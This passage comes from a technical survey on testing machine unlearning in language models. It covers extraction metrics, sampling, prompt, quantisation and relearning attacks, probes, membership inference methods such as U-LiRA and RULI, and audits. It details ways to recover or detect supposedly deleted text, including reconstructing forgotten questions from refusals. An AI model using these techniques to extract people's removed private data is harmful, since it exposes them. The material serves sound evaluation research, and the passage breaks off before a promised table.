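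Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) object to suppression as a goal in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*. Suppose a retrained model would give a set of answers a total probability of ρ, and the unlearned model gives them at most α, which is smaller than ρ. The two models' predictions then differ by at least ρ − α, however well the unlearned model handles everything else. In case C, a retrained model would still give "9 March" a probability of 0.06, so suppressing the date completely creates an error of at least 0.06. But suppressing too few answers leaves the model able to give the same information in other words.

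The unlearning method EASE tries to estimate what the forget set contributed to each prediction. It trains one small helper model on the forget set and similar retained text, and another on only the retained text. Each time the main model predicts a token, EASE subtracts a multiple of the first helper's scores from the main model's and adds back a multiple of the second's. EASE had the best overall score in five of six main tests on TOFU. But the main model's weights never change, so anyone who obtains them can run the model without the correction and recover the text. EASE therefore suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

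## Testing whether the unlearned model still produces the text

The simplest check after unlearning is to give the model the beginning of the removed text and see how it continues. If the model produces the rest, unlearning has not suppressed the text. If it produces something else, the tester knows only that one prompt failed under one decoding rule. Stronger tests change the decoding, the prompt or the weights, or examine the model's activations.

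| Test, from weakest to strongest | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| One greedy continuation | Text that is the model's second choice at a single step |
| Many sampled continuations | Text that needs a different prompt |
| Shifted or reworded prompts | Text that returns when someone changes the weights |
| Rounding the weights or retraining briefly | Information that this particular change doesn't bring out |
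| Reading or transplanting activations | Information in a form that the method can't decode |

Anyone who can query a model can run the first three tests, but the other two require its weights.

### Scoring a single continuation

For long passages, researchers usually score partial matches. In the unlearning benchmark *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then made them unlearn the novels or some of the articles. Their verbatim score uses ROUGE-L to compare the model's continuation of each forgotten passage with the true one. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If the series has m words and the texts have a and b words, the score is 2m / (a + b). MUSE averages this score over the forget set and reports it out of 100.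 *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software framework for such tests, applies the score to continuations of up to 128 tokens.

Jang and colleagues instead use n-gram overlap, the share of n-grams in the model's output that also occur in the true continuation. For example, if the training sentence was "Orla Venn was born on 9 March and plays the cello in Leeds" and the prompt stops after "on", the true continuation has eight tokens, counting each word or number as one.

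| Model's continuation | 3-gram overlap | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May and plays the cello in Cork | 3 of 6, or 0.50 | 12/16, or 0.75 |
| 9 March is when she was born in Cork | 0 of 7, or 0 | 6/17, or 0.35 |

The first continuation gets the birthday wrong but matches "and plays the", "plays the cello" and "the cello in". The second reveals the correct birthday but scores lower on both measures. For a short secret, the tester should therefore check only the secret's own tokens.

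Extraction likelihood, which Jang and colleagues introduced, averages the n-gram overlap over prompts of different lengths. For a sequence x of T tokens,

ELₙ(x) = (1 / (T − n)) × Σ overlapₙ(model's output after x₁ … x_t₋₁, true text x_t … x_T)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − n. They set n to 10, so the measure is undefined for a seven-token string. They count a sequence as forgotten when its score is no higher than the average for unseen text, which was 5.5% for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Gradient ascent lowered the average score of the forgotten sequences from 70.4% to 1.6%, well below that level.

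They also require a low memorisation accuracy, which is the share of tokens that the model ranks first when given the true tokens before them. Because the model is always given the true tokens, an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Extraction strength uses the same predictions but depends on where the mistakes occur. For a sequence of T tokens, it is 1 − k/T, where k is the smallest number of true tokens after which the model gets all the remaining ones right.

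If a model gets only the first token of a seven-token secret wrong, its memorisation accuracy and extraction strength are both 6/7, or 0.86. If it gets only the last token wrong, its accuracy is still 0.86 but its extraction strength is 0. An attacker could guess the last digit of a telephone number, so an extraction strength of 0 does not mean that the number is safe.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared 20 unlearning measures on 30 models trained with TOFU's forget set and 30 trained without it. Given one model of each kind, extraction strength identified the one trained on the forget set 89% of the time, and ROUGE did so 72% of the time. Among measures that use only a model's outputs, extraction strength also had the best overall rating once the researchers accounted for how stable each measure was when the weights changed.

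The table compares MUSE's verbatim scores for unlearned models with those of the original and retrained models, and adds a score for answering questions about the retained text.

| Model | News, verbatim | News, retained | Books, verbatim | Books, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 74.5 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA+GDR | 4.9 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
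| NPO+GDR | 1.2 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 22.8 |

Any two English passages share some words in the same order, so even a model that never trained on the articles scored 20.8. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer writes normal English. Gradient ascent (GA) reached zero on both forget sets, and its models could no longer answer any questions about the retained text.

### Sampling many times

Most chatbots sample their answers, and users can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what repeated attempts reveal. If S₁ to S_k are the scores of k sampled answers to one question,

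leak@k = expected value of the largest of S₁, …, S_k

If each answer is marked right or wrong, the chance that at least one of k independently sampled answers is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. The tester has to estimate p by sampling, because the model could reveal the same fact in many different wordings.

The researchers sampled 200 answers to each TOFU question from models with one billion parameters. They used another model to check whether each answer implied the correct one.

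| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GA+GDR | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But the retrained model's score also rose to 0.622, although it had never trained on the answers, so a rising score alone does not show failure. NPO's lead over the retrained model is stronger evidence, as it grew from 0.037 with one attempt to 0.123 with 128.

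One example shows how easily a lucky guess can be mistaken for a leak. A news article reported that bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, would become route 669. Under greedy decoding, none of the three unlearned models gave the new number, but each of them produced it at least once in 64 samples, as did the retrained model.

RULE, the researchers' own method, samples answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. It suppresses the answers far better than the other methods, but the model then answers correctly much less often than one that never trained on them.

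The sampling settings also affect how much text a test recovers. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. At p = 0.2, extra attempts on TOFU revealed almost nothing more, even at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities. This is probably because the most likely token often has a probability above 0.2, so it is the only one left to draw. Raising p to 1.0 brought the answers back even at a low temperature. Once sampling produces the first token of a secret, the model often gives the rest a high probability.

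### Changing the prompt

A developer usually tests an unlearned passage with the same prefix used to unlearn it, but a user may start elsewhere in the passage or misquote it. In 2024, Huang and colleagues took a set of passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised and made about 1,000 altered prompts for each. Some ended up to 20 tokens later than the original 50-token prompt, some dropped tokens from its beginning, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens reproduced, out of 50, with the most successful prompt of each kind.

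| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the first two methods, the share of passages that the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Choosing the best of 1,000 prompts favours the attacker, and a model never trained on the passages might also complete some of them, though it is unlikely to complete many because each match had to be 50 tokens long. Pruning resisted the altered prompts better, but the pruned model often responded to them with repetitive text.

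Newer tests search for effective prompts automatically. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used such a search on a TOFU model unlearned with NPO and obtained answers with a ROUGE-L score of 0.219, compared with 0.306 from the original model. Without a figure for a retrained model, it is unclear how much of the 0.219 came from knowledge left after unlearning.

These tests assume that the tester knows which text the developer removed. Outsiders may not know, but they can sometimes find out. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) introduced Targeted Active Search, an attack that uses only a model's written answers and exploits the unusual refusals that some unlearning methods produce. The attack identified all the people or organisations whose data had been unlearned, and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten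 questions. It doesn't recover the answers, but a question linking a patient to HIV treatment is sensitive by itself. The attacker had questions from the retain set, and the benchmarks repeat the same kinds of question, so the attack would probably work less well on ordinary training data.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a model before releasing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If the weights range from w_min to w_max, simple rounding divides the range into intervals of width

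Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 16

and gives every weight in an interval the same value. Unlearning changes a rounded weight only if it moves the weight into a different interval.

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared the weights of Llama 2 7B before and after GA+GDR unlearning on MUSE's news articles. The average weight changed by about 0.00003, while the quantisation intervals were 0.268 wide. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval, a change of that size moves it into another interval about 1 time in 9,000. When they set the intervals separately for each weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights kept their original 4-bit value. Practical quantisers usually set the intervals for smaller blocks of weights, which makes them narrower, so more of the changes should survive quantisation.

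Rounding the unlearned model's weights from 16 bits to 4 raised its verbatim score from 0 to 24.4, compared with 36.2 for the original model at 4 bits. However, the 16-bit unlearned model was badly damaged. It scored 0.7 on questions about retained text, and rounding raised this to 49.0. Rounding therefore reversed the general damage along with the unlearning, so the result provides little evidence about unlearning that leaves a model usable.

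In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) tested unlearned models after quantisation. After they used GA+GDR to unlearn the Harry Potter novels, Llama 2 7B had a verbatim score of 0 and a retained score of 68.7. Quantising it to 4 bits left the verbatim score at 0 but lowered the retained score to 53.8. Across all six unlearning methods and both datasets, quantisation never raised the verbatim score by more than 0.4 points. On the news articles, however, GA+GDR had barely reduced the score before quantisation, so there was little unlearning to undo. The conflict with Mishra and Mehreen's result is unresolved, so it is safest to test the same quantised version that users will receive.

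Both papers propose a fix. Mishra and Mehreen's is a penalty that applies when the unlearned model gives tokens in the forgotten text scores too close to the original model's. This does not guarantee that any single weight moves far, because many small changes can add up to a large difference in the output. In their results, the 4-bit verbatim score with the penalty was between 24.2 and 37.0, so it did not stop the text from returning.

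Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This lets them use a learning rate at least ten times the usual one with less risk to the rest of the model. They merge the additional weights into the model before rounding. With NPO+GDR on the novels, the retained score fell from 59.7 to 58.1 at 4 bits with LoRA, and from 60.1 to 50.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. The 4-bit verbatim score was also lower with LoRA, at 20.3 compared with 41.2. On the news articles, however, the verbatim score was higher with LoRA, at 37.8 compared with 23.9. LoRA's main advantage is that rounding usually changes the model less. SURE, an earlier method, makes large changes only to the parts of the model that contribute most to the forgotten text.

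### Retraining briefly

A person with the weights can also fine-tune the model on some of the removed text and see how quickly the rest returns. In 2026, Reisizadeh and colleagues took models that had unlearned MUSE's news articles and trained them for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The verbatim score rose from 0.3 to 41.5 for the model unlearned with NPO, and from 0 to 41.3 for one unlearned with a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. In a 2026 study of copyrighted books, Xinyue Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can revive a model's recall of the books.

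A fast recovery may mean that unlearning only hid the text, but any model learns something from being trained on the text. The SimNPO model's score rose from 13.9 to 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3, so the extra training probably taught it some of the text again. To separate the two explanations, a tester has to give the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the text. Suppose ten training steps on Orla Venn's sentence raise the probability of "9 March" to 0.6 in the unlearned model. If the same steps raise it to 0.55 in the retrained model, the tester has found almost no hidden memory. If they raise it to only 0.05, the unlearned model very likely still retained some of the sentence.

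Lee, Kim and Jo made this comparison, training unlearned and retrained models for one pass over TOFU's forget set. If a measure changes by Δ_u in the unlearned model and Δ_r in the retrained one, their stability score for it is

R = 1 − |Δ_u − Δ_r| / (|Δ_u| + |Δ_r|)

A score of 1 means that both models changed equally. The average was 0.20 for ROUGE, which means one model changed about nine times as much as the other, and the researchers report that the unlearned models recovered far faster. For extraction strength, the average was 0.77, a ratio of about 1.6. These results are good evidence that unlearned models relearn the answers to these questions faster than a model learns them for the first time, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the measure.

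A stricter version of the test is to train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten passages and measure recall only on the others. The comparison with a retrained model is still necessary, because the passages may share facts or wording.

### Looking inside the model

A model can hold information that doesn't affect its output. Its last layer computes the token scores from the hidden state, the list of activations for the current position. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a change in the hidden state that only does this can't be detected from the text. Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved that a model can keep a large amount of information this way while its output reveals none of it.

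To look for such information, researchers trained a separate output layer, called a probe, on the hidden states at each layer of an unlearned model. They used 80% of the questions the model was meant to forget for training and tested the probes on the rest. For example, when asked what year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO) answered 2004, but a probe a few layers before the end gave the correct answer, 2005. Probes also recovered parts of news articles from models whose verbatim scores were close to zero.

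The experiment compared the unlearned models with the original but not with a retrained model, so some of the recovered answers may have been guesses. TOFU also has 20 questions about each author, so a probe trained on some of them may be better at guessing the answers to the others.

The researchers then developed PARS, an unlearning method that trains the model to defeat the probes. After relearning, the PARS model's verbatim score on the news articles was 26.8, about 35% lower than the score for the version of NPO designed to resist relearning. This is a useful improvement, but fine-tuning still brought back a good deal of text.

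Lee, Kim and Jo avoid training a probe by using activation patching, in which they transplant hidden states from one model into another. They need three models: the original, the unlearned one and a retrained one. First, they transplant the retrained model's hidden states into the original at one layer, at the positions that predict the answer. They record how far the average log-probability of the correct answer falls. Then they do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states. If d_r and d_u are the two falls, the share of the knowledge erased at that layer is

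d_u / d_r, limited to between 0 and 1

For one answer, "historical fiction", the fall at layer 13 was 1.299 with the retrained model's states and 0.299 with the unlearned model's, a share of 0.23. The overall score averages these shares over the layers, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model's states caused a larger fall. For this answer it was 0.21, so most of the knowledge was still there. A simpler method, which applies the model's output layer directly to each layer's states, gave 0.80. Unlearning had probably changed the form of the hidden states so that the output layer could no longer read them, although the original model's later layers could.

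In the comparison of 20 measures, this score best distinguished models trained on the forget set from those trained without it, with a success rate of 97%. The effect of a single unlearning method can also vary widely between questions. One model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set had an average score of 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and other facts.

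The main advantage of this method is that it compares the unlearned model with a retrained one from the start. Its main limitation is that developers rarely have a retrained model. Without one, they can still rank unlearned models by how far their hidden states lower the original model's log-probabilities, and the ranking was almost the same across 150 models. But they can't tell how close any model is to complete removal. A high score doesn't rule out excessive unlearning, because the score is capped at 1 even when the change goes beyond that of the retrained model. Lee, Kim and Jo tested the method mainly on short answers from a one-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how well it would work on a long passage. A low score doesn't mean a user could obtain the text, because the test uses the original model's later layers to decode it.

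## Testing whether an unlearned n-gram can still be detected

Even after a model stops producing a string, it may be possible to tell that the developer once trained it on that string. For example, the model may give Orla Venn's birthday a suspiciously low probability. Such evidence can be damaging on its own if the data came from somewhere like a clinic. Researchers look for it with membership inference attacks adapted to unlearned models, in which the attacker already has the string and tries to find out whether the developer trained on it.

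### One rule for all strings, or one rule for each

The attacker plays the guessing game described earlier, trying to tell unlearned strings from ones the model never trained on. In the version by Hayes and colleagues, the attacker also knows how the developer trained and unlearned the model, and can draw more data from the same source. Few real attackers know that much, but the researchers assume it because the failure of a weak attack is poor evidence that unlearning worked.

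Even when an attack's accuracy is near 50%, which suggests good unlearning, the attack can still identify a few strings with near certainty. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, which is the share of unlearned strings the attack detects while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the others.

Most tests of unlearning have used population attacks, which apply one rule to every string, such as flagging any string whose loss is below a threshold. The invented losses below, averaged over each string's seven tokens, show the weakness of this approach.

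| String | Loss if the model never trained on it | Loss after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| "the end of the Second World War" | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Seven words from an unusual poem | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The average loss is 3.0 in both columns, so comparing averages does not distinguish them. No single cut-off separates them either, because unlearning left the first string too improbable and the second too probable. A per-example attack uses a separate rule for each string, so it will detect both if each loss varies by only about 0.1 between training runs.

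Shadow models trained without a short string also provide an otherwise missing baseline for how predictable that exact string is.

### How U-LiRA and RULI work

Hayes and colleagues built their per-example attack, U-LiRA, from an earlier membership inference attack called LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. For a language model, it works as follows:

1. Train a shadow model on data that include the string, unlearn the string, and record its loss.
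2. Train another shadow model without the string and record its loss there.
3. Repeat both steps with other samples of data or other random orderings.
4. Fit a normal distribution to each of the two sets of losses.
5. Measure the string's loss in the model under test, and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second.

If the ratio is above 1, the attacker guesses that the developer unlearned the string. For image classifiers, the attack uses a rescaled probability of the correct label instead of the loss.

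*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, by Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, changed the comparison because unlearning some strings also alters the losses of strings the model never trained on. Their attack, RULI, adds shadow models that unlearned other strings but never trained on the target string. In these models the target is "held out". Suppose the target's losses in each kind of shadow model have the following averages, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

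| What happened to the string | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The model trained on it and then unlearned it | 4.0 |
| Held out: the model never trained on it but unlearned other strings | 3.0 |
| Retrained: the model never trained on it and unlearned nothing | 2.0 |

An attacker who has only the unlearned model needs to tell the first case from the second. For a loss of x, the likelihood ratio is

exp(((x − 3)² − (x − 4)²) / (2 × 0.5²)) = exp(4x − 14)

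A loss of 4.0 gives a likelihood ratio of e², or about 7.4, so if the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the developer unlearned the string is 88%. A loss of 3.5 gives a ratio of 1, and a loss of 3.0 gives 0.14. An unusually low probability for the string is therefore evidence that it was unlearned. If the losses are averages over seven tokens, the whole string is about 1,100 times less probable at 4.0 than at 3.0. An attacker who flags every loss above 3.5 will be right 84% of the time.

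U-LiRA would use the retrained models, with an average of 2.0, as its reference. Its cut-off would then be 3.0, halfway between 2.0 and 4.0, so it would wrongly flag half of the held-out strings and its accuracy would fall to 74%. RULI's reference is the right one when the attack is meant to measure what an outsider can learn from the unlearned model.

Measuring efficacy, or how closely the unlearned model resembles a retrained one, still requires the retrained models. RULI takes the loss of each unlearned string from the unlearned model and the loss of each excluded string from a model trained without it, then tries to tell the two kinds of loss apart. Privacy leakage is what an attacker can infer from the unlearned model alone. Efficacy can be poor without any leakage. If the unlearned and held-out losses both averaged 4.0 in the example, the attacker would learn nothing, but a developer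 with a retrained model would easily see the difference between the two models.

RULI also replaces the normal distribution with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at each recorded loss and adds the bumps together. This can fit distributions with long tails or several peaks. Hayes and colleagues had already constructed a case in which the unlearned values formed two peaks but had almost the same mean and variance as the reference values. U-LiRA's normal distributions gave an accuracy of about 58% in this case, while kernel density estimation gave nearly 80%. However, a density estimated from a few losses is rough.

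RULI saves computation by testing many strings with the same shadow models. In each model, a third of the target strings stay in the training data, a third are unlearned, and a third are held out. The strings rotate through these roles across models, so each string has each role in a third of the models.

### Facts, falsehoods and random strings in PaLM 2

Hayes and colleagues tried U-LiRA on a version of Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts with good answers and 300 examples of their own: 100 random strings, 100 personal facts (such as the salary of an invented Jane Doe), and 100 false answers (such as that the moon is made of cheese and cardboard). After 15 passes, the model could complete all 300 under greedy decoding. They then unlearned one group at a time for ten passes, using either gradient ascent or further training on retained data, and ran U-LiRA after every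 pass.

U-LiRA's accuracy on the personal facts and false answers fell slowly and was still about 80% at the end. The random strings, by contrast, were hardest to detect after two passes, when their losses overlapped with those in models that had never trained on them. Their losses then kept rising, and by the tenth pass U-LiRA was as accurate as it had been before unlearning. A population attack did much worse throughout, so a developer who relied on it might have concluded that unlearning had succeeded.

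The 80% figure probably overstates what an outsider could detect. The attack had to tell unlearned models from models that had never trained on the examples, so in RULI's terms it measured efficacy rather than privacy leakage. The comparison models had also trained on none of the 300 added examples, while each unlearned model had kept 200 of them, which may explain some of the difference. Each distribution was estimated from only ten shadow models.

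The researchers also tried to design an unlearning run that U-LiRA could not detect. At each step, they left out any random string whose log-probability had fallen to its average in models never trained on it. They ended the run once more than half of the strings were being left out. U-LiRA was still right over 75% of the time, because many strings kept getting less probable after the run had stopped using them. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. Stopping separately for each string is still sensible, but it can't fully protect strings that resemble others in the forget set.

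### Detecting seven-token strings

Naderloui and colleagues tested RULI on 1,000 target 7-grams (strings of seven tokens), each with a prefix. They fine-tuned two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT2-small, on 15,000 WikiText-103 records totalling over a million tokens. They ran five ordinary training passes and two more that taught the models to continue prefixes. They then unlearned the targets with GA+GDR or with NPO plus retained data, and trained the models for two more passes on the retained data alone to repair any damage.

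They trained 60 shadow models and recorded each target's loss over its seven tokens. The roles were divided evenly, so each distribution was based on about 20 losses. The privacy leakage test used 250 unlearned 7-grams and 250 that the model had never trained on. RULI beat a population attack for both models and both unlearning methods, and its TPR at 1% FPR reached 54% with GA+GDR. Pythia-70m generally leaked more than GPT2-small. The efficacy test used 200 strings of each kind, and RULI distinguished unlearned from retrained behaviour with up to 90% accuracy.

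Differences between the two groups of text are unlikely to explain these results. Both groups were random samples from the same part of WikiText-103, and exact 7-gram matches between them were rare. It is less clear how far the results apply to other models, because several passes of fine-tuning leave a stronger trace than one appearance in a huge pretraining corpus, and the tested models are tiny by current standards.

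The 54% detection rate is also imprecise, because the cut-off for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the two or three never-trained strings, out of 250, that look most like unlearned ones. With two false positives among 250, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 2.9%. In the example with losses averaging 4.0 and 3.0, a cut-off with a 0.1% false-positive rate would detect 14% of unlearned strings, while one with a 2.9% rate would detect 54%. The experiment's 54% was also the best result among several combinations of model and method, so it is likely to be an overestimate. The experiment is good evidence that some unlearned 7-grams remain detectable, but weak evidence of how many.

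A detection rate of 54% would mean that RULI correctly flagged 135 of the 250 unlearned strings. Outside an experiment, unlearned strings would be far rarer. If an attacker had 100,000 candidate strings and the developer had unlearned 100 of them, the same attack would flag 54 of those and about 1,000 others, so only about one flagged string in twenty would actually have been unlearned. The attack is more dangerous to someone if the attacker already has good reason to suspect that their data was unlearned.

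Detection could still help an attacker recover a secret that has few possible values. Someone who knew the sentence about Orla Venn but not her birthday could test all 366 dates. At the rates above, the attack would have a 54% chance of flagging the right date and would also flag about four wrong ones. That would narrow the search considerably but not identify the date. For a seven-digit telephone number, the same method would flag about 100,000 wrong numbers.

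### Choosing the hardest examples

A test can also miss failures if it uses the wrong examples. If a model predicts a sentence equally well whether or not it was trained on it, no attack will detect that sentence, however poor the unlearning. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* that randomly chosen text often has this problem. Their test, U-LiRA+, adapts U-LiRA by using deliberately mislabelled examples, such as "I love this movie so much!" labelled as negative. A model is unlikely to give the wrong label unless it has trained on that example, so a successful attack is easier to interpret.

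Two language models, OPT-1.3b and Pythia-1.4b, were fine-tuned to classify synthetic comments by the writer's income. The table gives the percentage of unlearned examples detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The KL method unlearns by pushing the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's.

| Model state | OPT, U-LiRA+ | OPT, U-LiRA | Pythia, U-LiRA+ | Pythia, U-LiRA |
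|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.8 | 12.3 | 79.2 | 14.0 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.1 | 8.3 | 57.8 | 14.3 |
| KL | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| NPO | 61.8 | 8.8 | 77.2 | 13.7 |

KL looks almost completely successful on OPT under the ordinary test, but U-LiRA+ still detects 41.6% of the examples. NPO barely helped on Pythia. Gradient ascent and KL swap ranks between the two models, so the results don't show that either is generally safer. The outcome may depend heavily on how long each method runs and on its step size.

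The percentages are all multiples of 1/351, which implies 351 unlearned examples. If the number of unseen examples is similar, a 0.1% false positive rate means no false positives. That result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, so the test is too small to establish a rate as low as 0.1%. The large differences in the table are still convincing.

U-LiRA+ works on classification, and Du and colleagues say researchers have hardly explored equivalent examples for text generation. A 7-gram has no label to falsify, so the nearest substitute is a canary with random digits or a false answer like those in the PaLM 2 experiment. Such examples show how badly unlearning can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails on ordinary sentences.

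### MUSE's privacy-leakage score

MUSE also measures leakage, but without shadow models. It scores each passage by the average log-probability of its least probable tokens. It then computes an AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen passage it never trained on. The privacy-leakage score compares this figure for the unlearned and retrained models:

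PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

The result is usually given as a percentage, with 0 as the ideal. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.1 scores −80%, because the forgotten passages still look too familiar. An AUC of 0.9 gives +80%, because they now look too unfamiliar. A developer can use the sign to decide whether to unlearn more or less.

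But this is a population attack, which scores the forget set as a whole, so a set in which half the passages are too familiar to the model and half too unfamiliar can score close to 0. The measure also requires a retrained model, and it suits long passages better than 7-grams. The least probable fifth of a seven-token string is roughly one token, so the score would depend on a single prediction.

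### The cost of shadow models

Shadow models greatly increase the compute needed for testing. RULI's 60 shadow models were practical because fine-tuning a small model on a million tokens takes little compute. For a model trained from scratch, the same test would mean training 60 more models, and a developer with enough compute for that could instead retrain once without the string. Sharing shadow models between targets reduces the compute needed. For a set of 1,200 images, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes about 36 times as much compute as training one shadow model, while U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much. They still consider per-example attacks potentially impractical for large language models.

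Running the full test on a small model takes less compute, and the result can be used to choose an unlearning method for the large one. In image experiments, Hayes and colleagues found that population attacks and U-LiRA ranked unlearning methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs less compute can help with the choice, but it can't establish that the chosen method is private. A ranking from one model may also not hold for another, since Du and colleagues' ranking changed between two models of similar size.

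### Newer tests and their weaknesses

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on image classifiers in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*. They separate "audit mode", in which the tester sets the cut-offs using the true membership labels, from "attack mode", in which an outsider has to estimate the cut-offs. In their standard experiment, a simple rule based on the model's confidence in the correct label was 82% accurate in audit mode, compared with 74% for LiRA. In attack mode, the figures were 80% and 67%.

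This makes simple tests worth trying first, but LiRA was at a disadvantage because the researchers trained only five shadow models, and it needs enough of them to estimate a distribution for each example. The simple rule also lost its lead on a model that had been pretrained before fine-tuning, with 58% accuracy to LiRA's 60%. The language-model experiments used models of this kind.

Chen and colleagues propose a useful check before any test of unlearning, which is to run the attack on the forget set with both the original model and one retrained without that set. A reliable attack should identify the examples as members for the original model and as non-members for the retrained one. If it can't, its failure to detect them in an unlearned model isn't evidence that unlearning worked. The check doesn't test the unlearned model itself, and it again requires a retrained model.

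Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, avoid shadow models altogether. They object that ordinary membership inference learns to separate training examples from unseen ones, while unlearned examples may resemble neither. Their method, statistical membership inference, treats the unlearned examples' features (numbers taken from inside the network) as a mixture:

unlearned features ≈ (1 − ρ) × member features + ρ × non-member features

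The method estimates ρ, the share of unlearned examples that look like non-members, by finding the mixture that best matches the statistics of the unlearned examples. On one image classifier, the more accurate version took about four seconds, compared with about 41 minutes to train a single shadow model.

The faster version is less accurate. For fully retrained models, where ρ should be 100%, it gave about 90% to 94%, so a developer can't treat ρ as the exact percentage forgotten. The estimate needed about 200 examples to become stable, and it describes the set as a whole. A ρ of 90% could mean that the model remembers every example slightly or a tenth of them perfectly. The method could also miss excessive unlearning. If members had an average loss of 1.0, non-members 3.0 and unlearned examples 4.0, no mixture of members and non-members could have an average of 4.0. A method that matched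 only these averages would give ρ = 100%, which would indicate complete forgetting. Sun and colleagues tested SMI only on image classifiers, so its value for short strings is unknown.

Their theoretical objection is weaker than it sounds. They derive an upper limit on the attack's error and show that a mismatch between the attack's training examples and the unlearned ones raises that limit. A higher limit allows more error but doesn't prove that there is more. RULI also reduces the mismatch by training on the losses of unlearned examples. But they are right, as Hayes and colleagues also argue, that a failed attack doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything.

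A person who asks for deletion may want evidence that the developer did something. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose an audit that the developer runs with both the original and the unlearned model. For each answer, it computes the average over the tokens of

log(probability in the original model) − log(probability in the unlearned model)

The audit works if this gap is reliably larger for the forget set than for the retain set. Where it isn't, extra training called GapWiden pushes the average gap for forgotten answers up to at least 6, which lowers the probability of a typical token about 400-fold. The wider gap makes the forgotten text easier for outsiders to detect, so a second step called GapVeil hides the difference. It generates answers with the original model, rejects any with a large gap, and generates again without the rejected words.

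Tiwary and colleagues added these steps to eleven unlearning methods. The average audit score on TOFU's invented authors was nearly perfect. The attacker's AUC differed from 0.5 by 0.10 to 0.37 without GapVeil and by 0.11 to 0.15 with it, so the worst leaks shrank but some leakage remained. The average score on retained text from MUSE's news articles fell from 0.57 to 0.38, apparently because the filter blocked answers that overlapped with the forgotten articles. The attack used general signs of abnormal output, so an attack with a separate rule for each string might detect more.

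The audit also measures how much the model changed rather than whether it forgot. If the probability of Orla Venn's birthday fell from 0.95 to 0.003, the level in a retrained model, the gap would be 5.8. If it fell to 0.00001, the gap would be 11.5, which would look like better evidence of deletion even though a probability so far below the retrained model's reveals the date. Users would also have to trust the developer's figures. GapVeil suppresses the data rather than removing it, because the developer keeps the original model and uses it to write the answers. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtained the weights of either model might be able to use the gap to extract the deleted data, and they advise against using the method for models with public weights.

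## Recovering text by comparing the model before and after unlearning

An attacker who has the model from both before and after unlearning can compare the probabilities the two versions assign to text. Training raised the probability of the forgotten text and unlearning lowered it, so the largest drops point to what the developer removed. An attacker who has only the unlearned model must guess how it would have behaved without unlearning.

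Case B shows how much this helps. In that case, training raised the probability of Orla Venn's birthday only from 0.003 to 0.03. Suppose the developer retrains the model without her sentence. The table gives invented probabilities for the date after "Orla Venn was born on", treating each date as one token.

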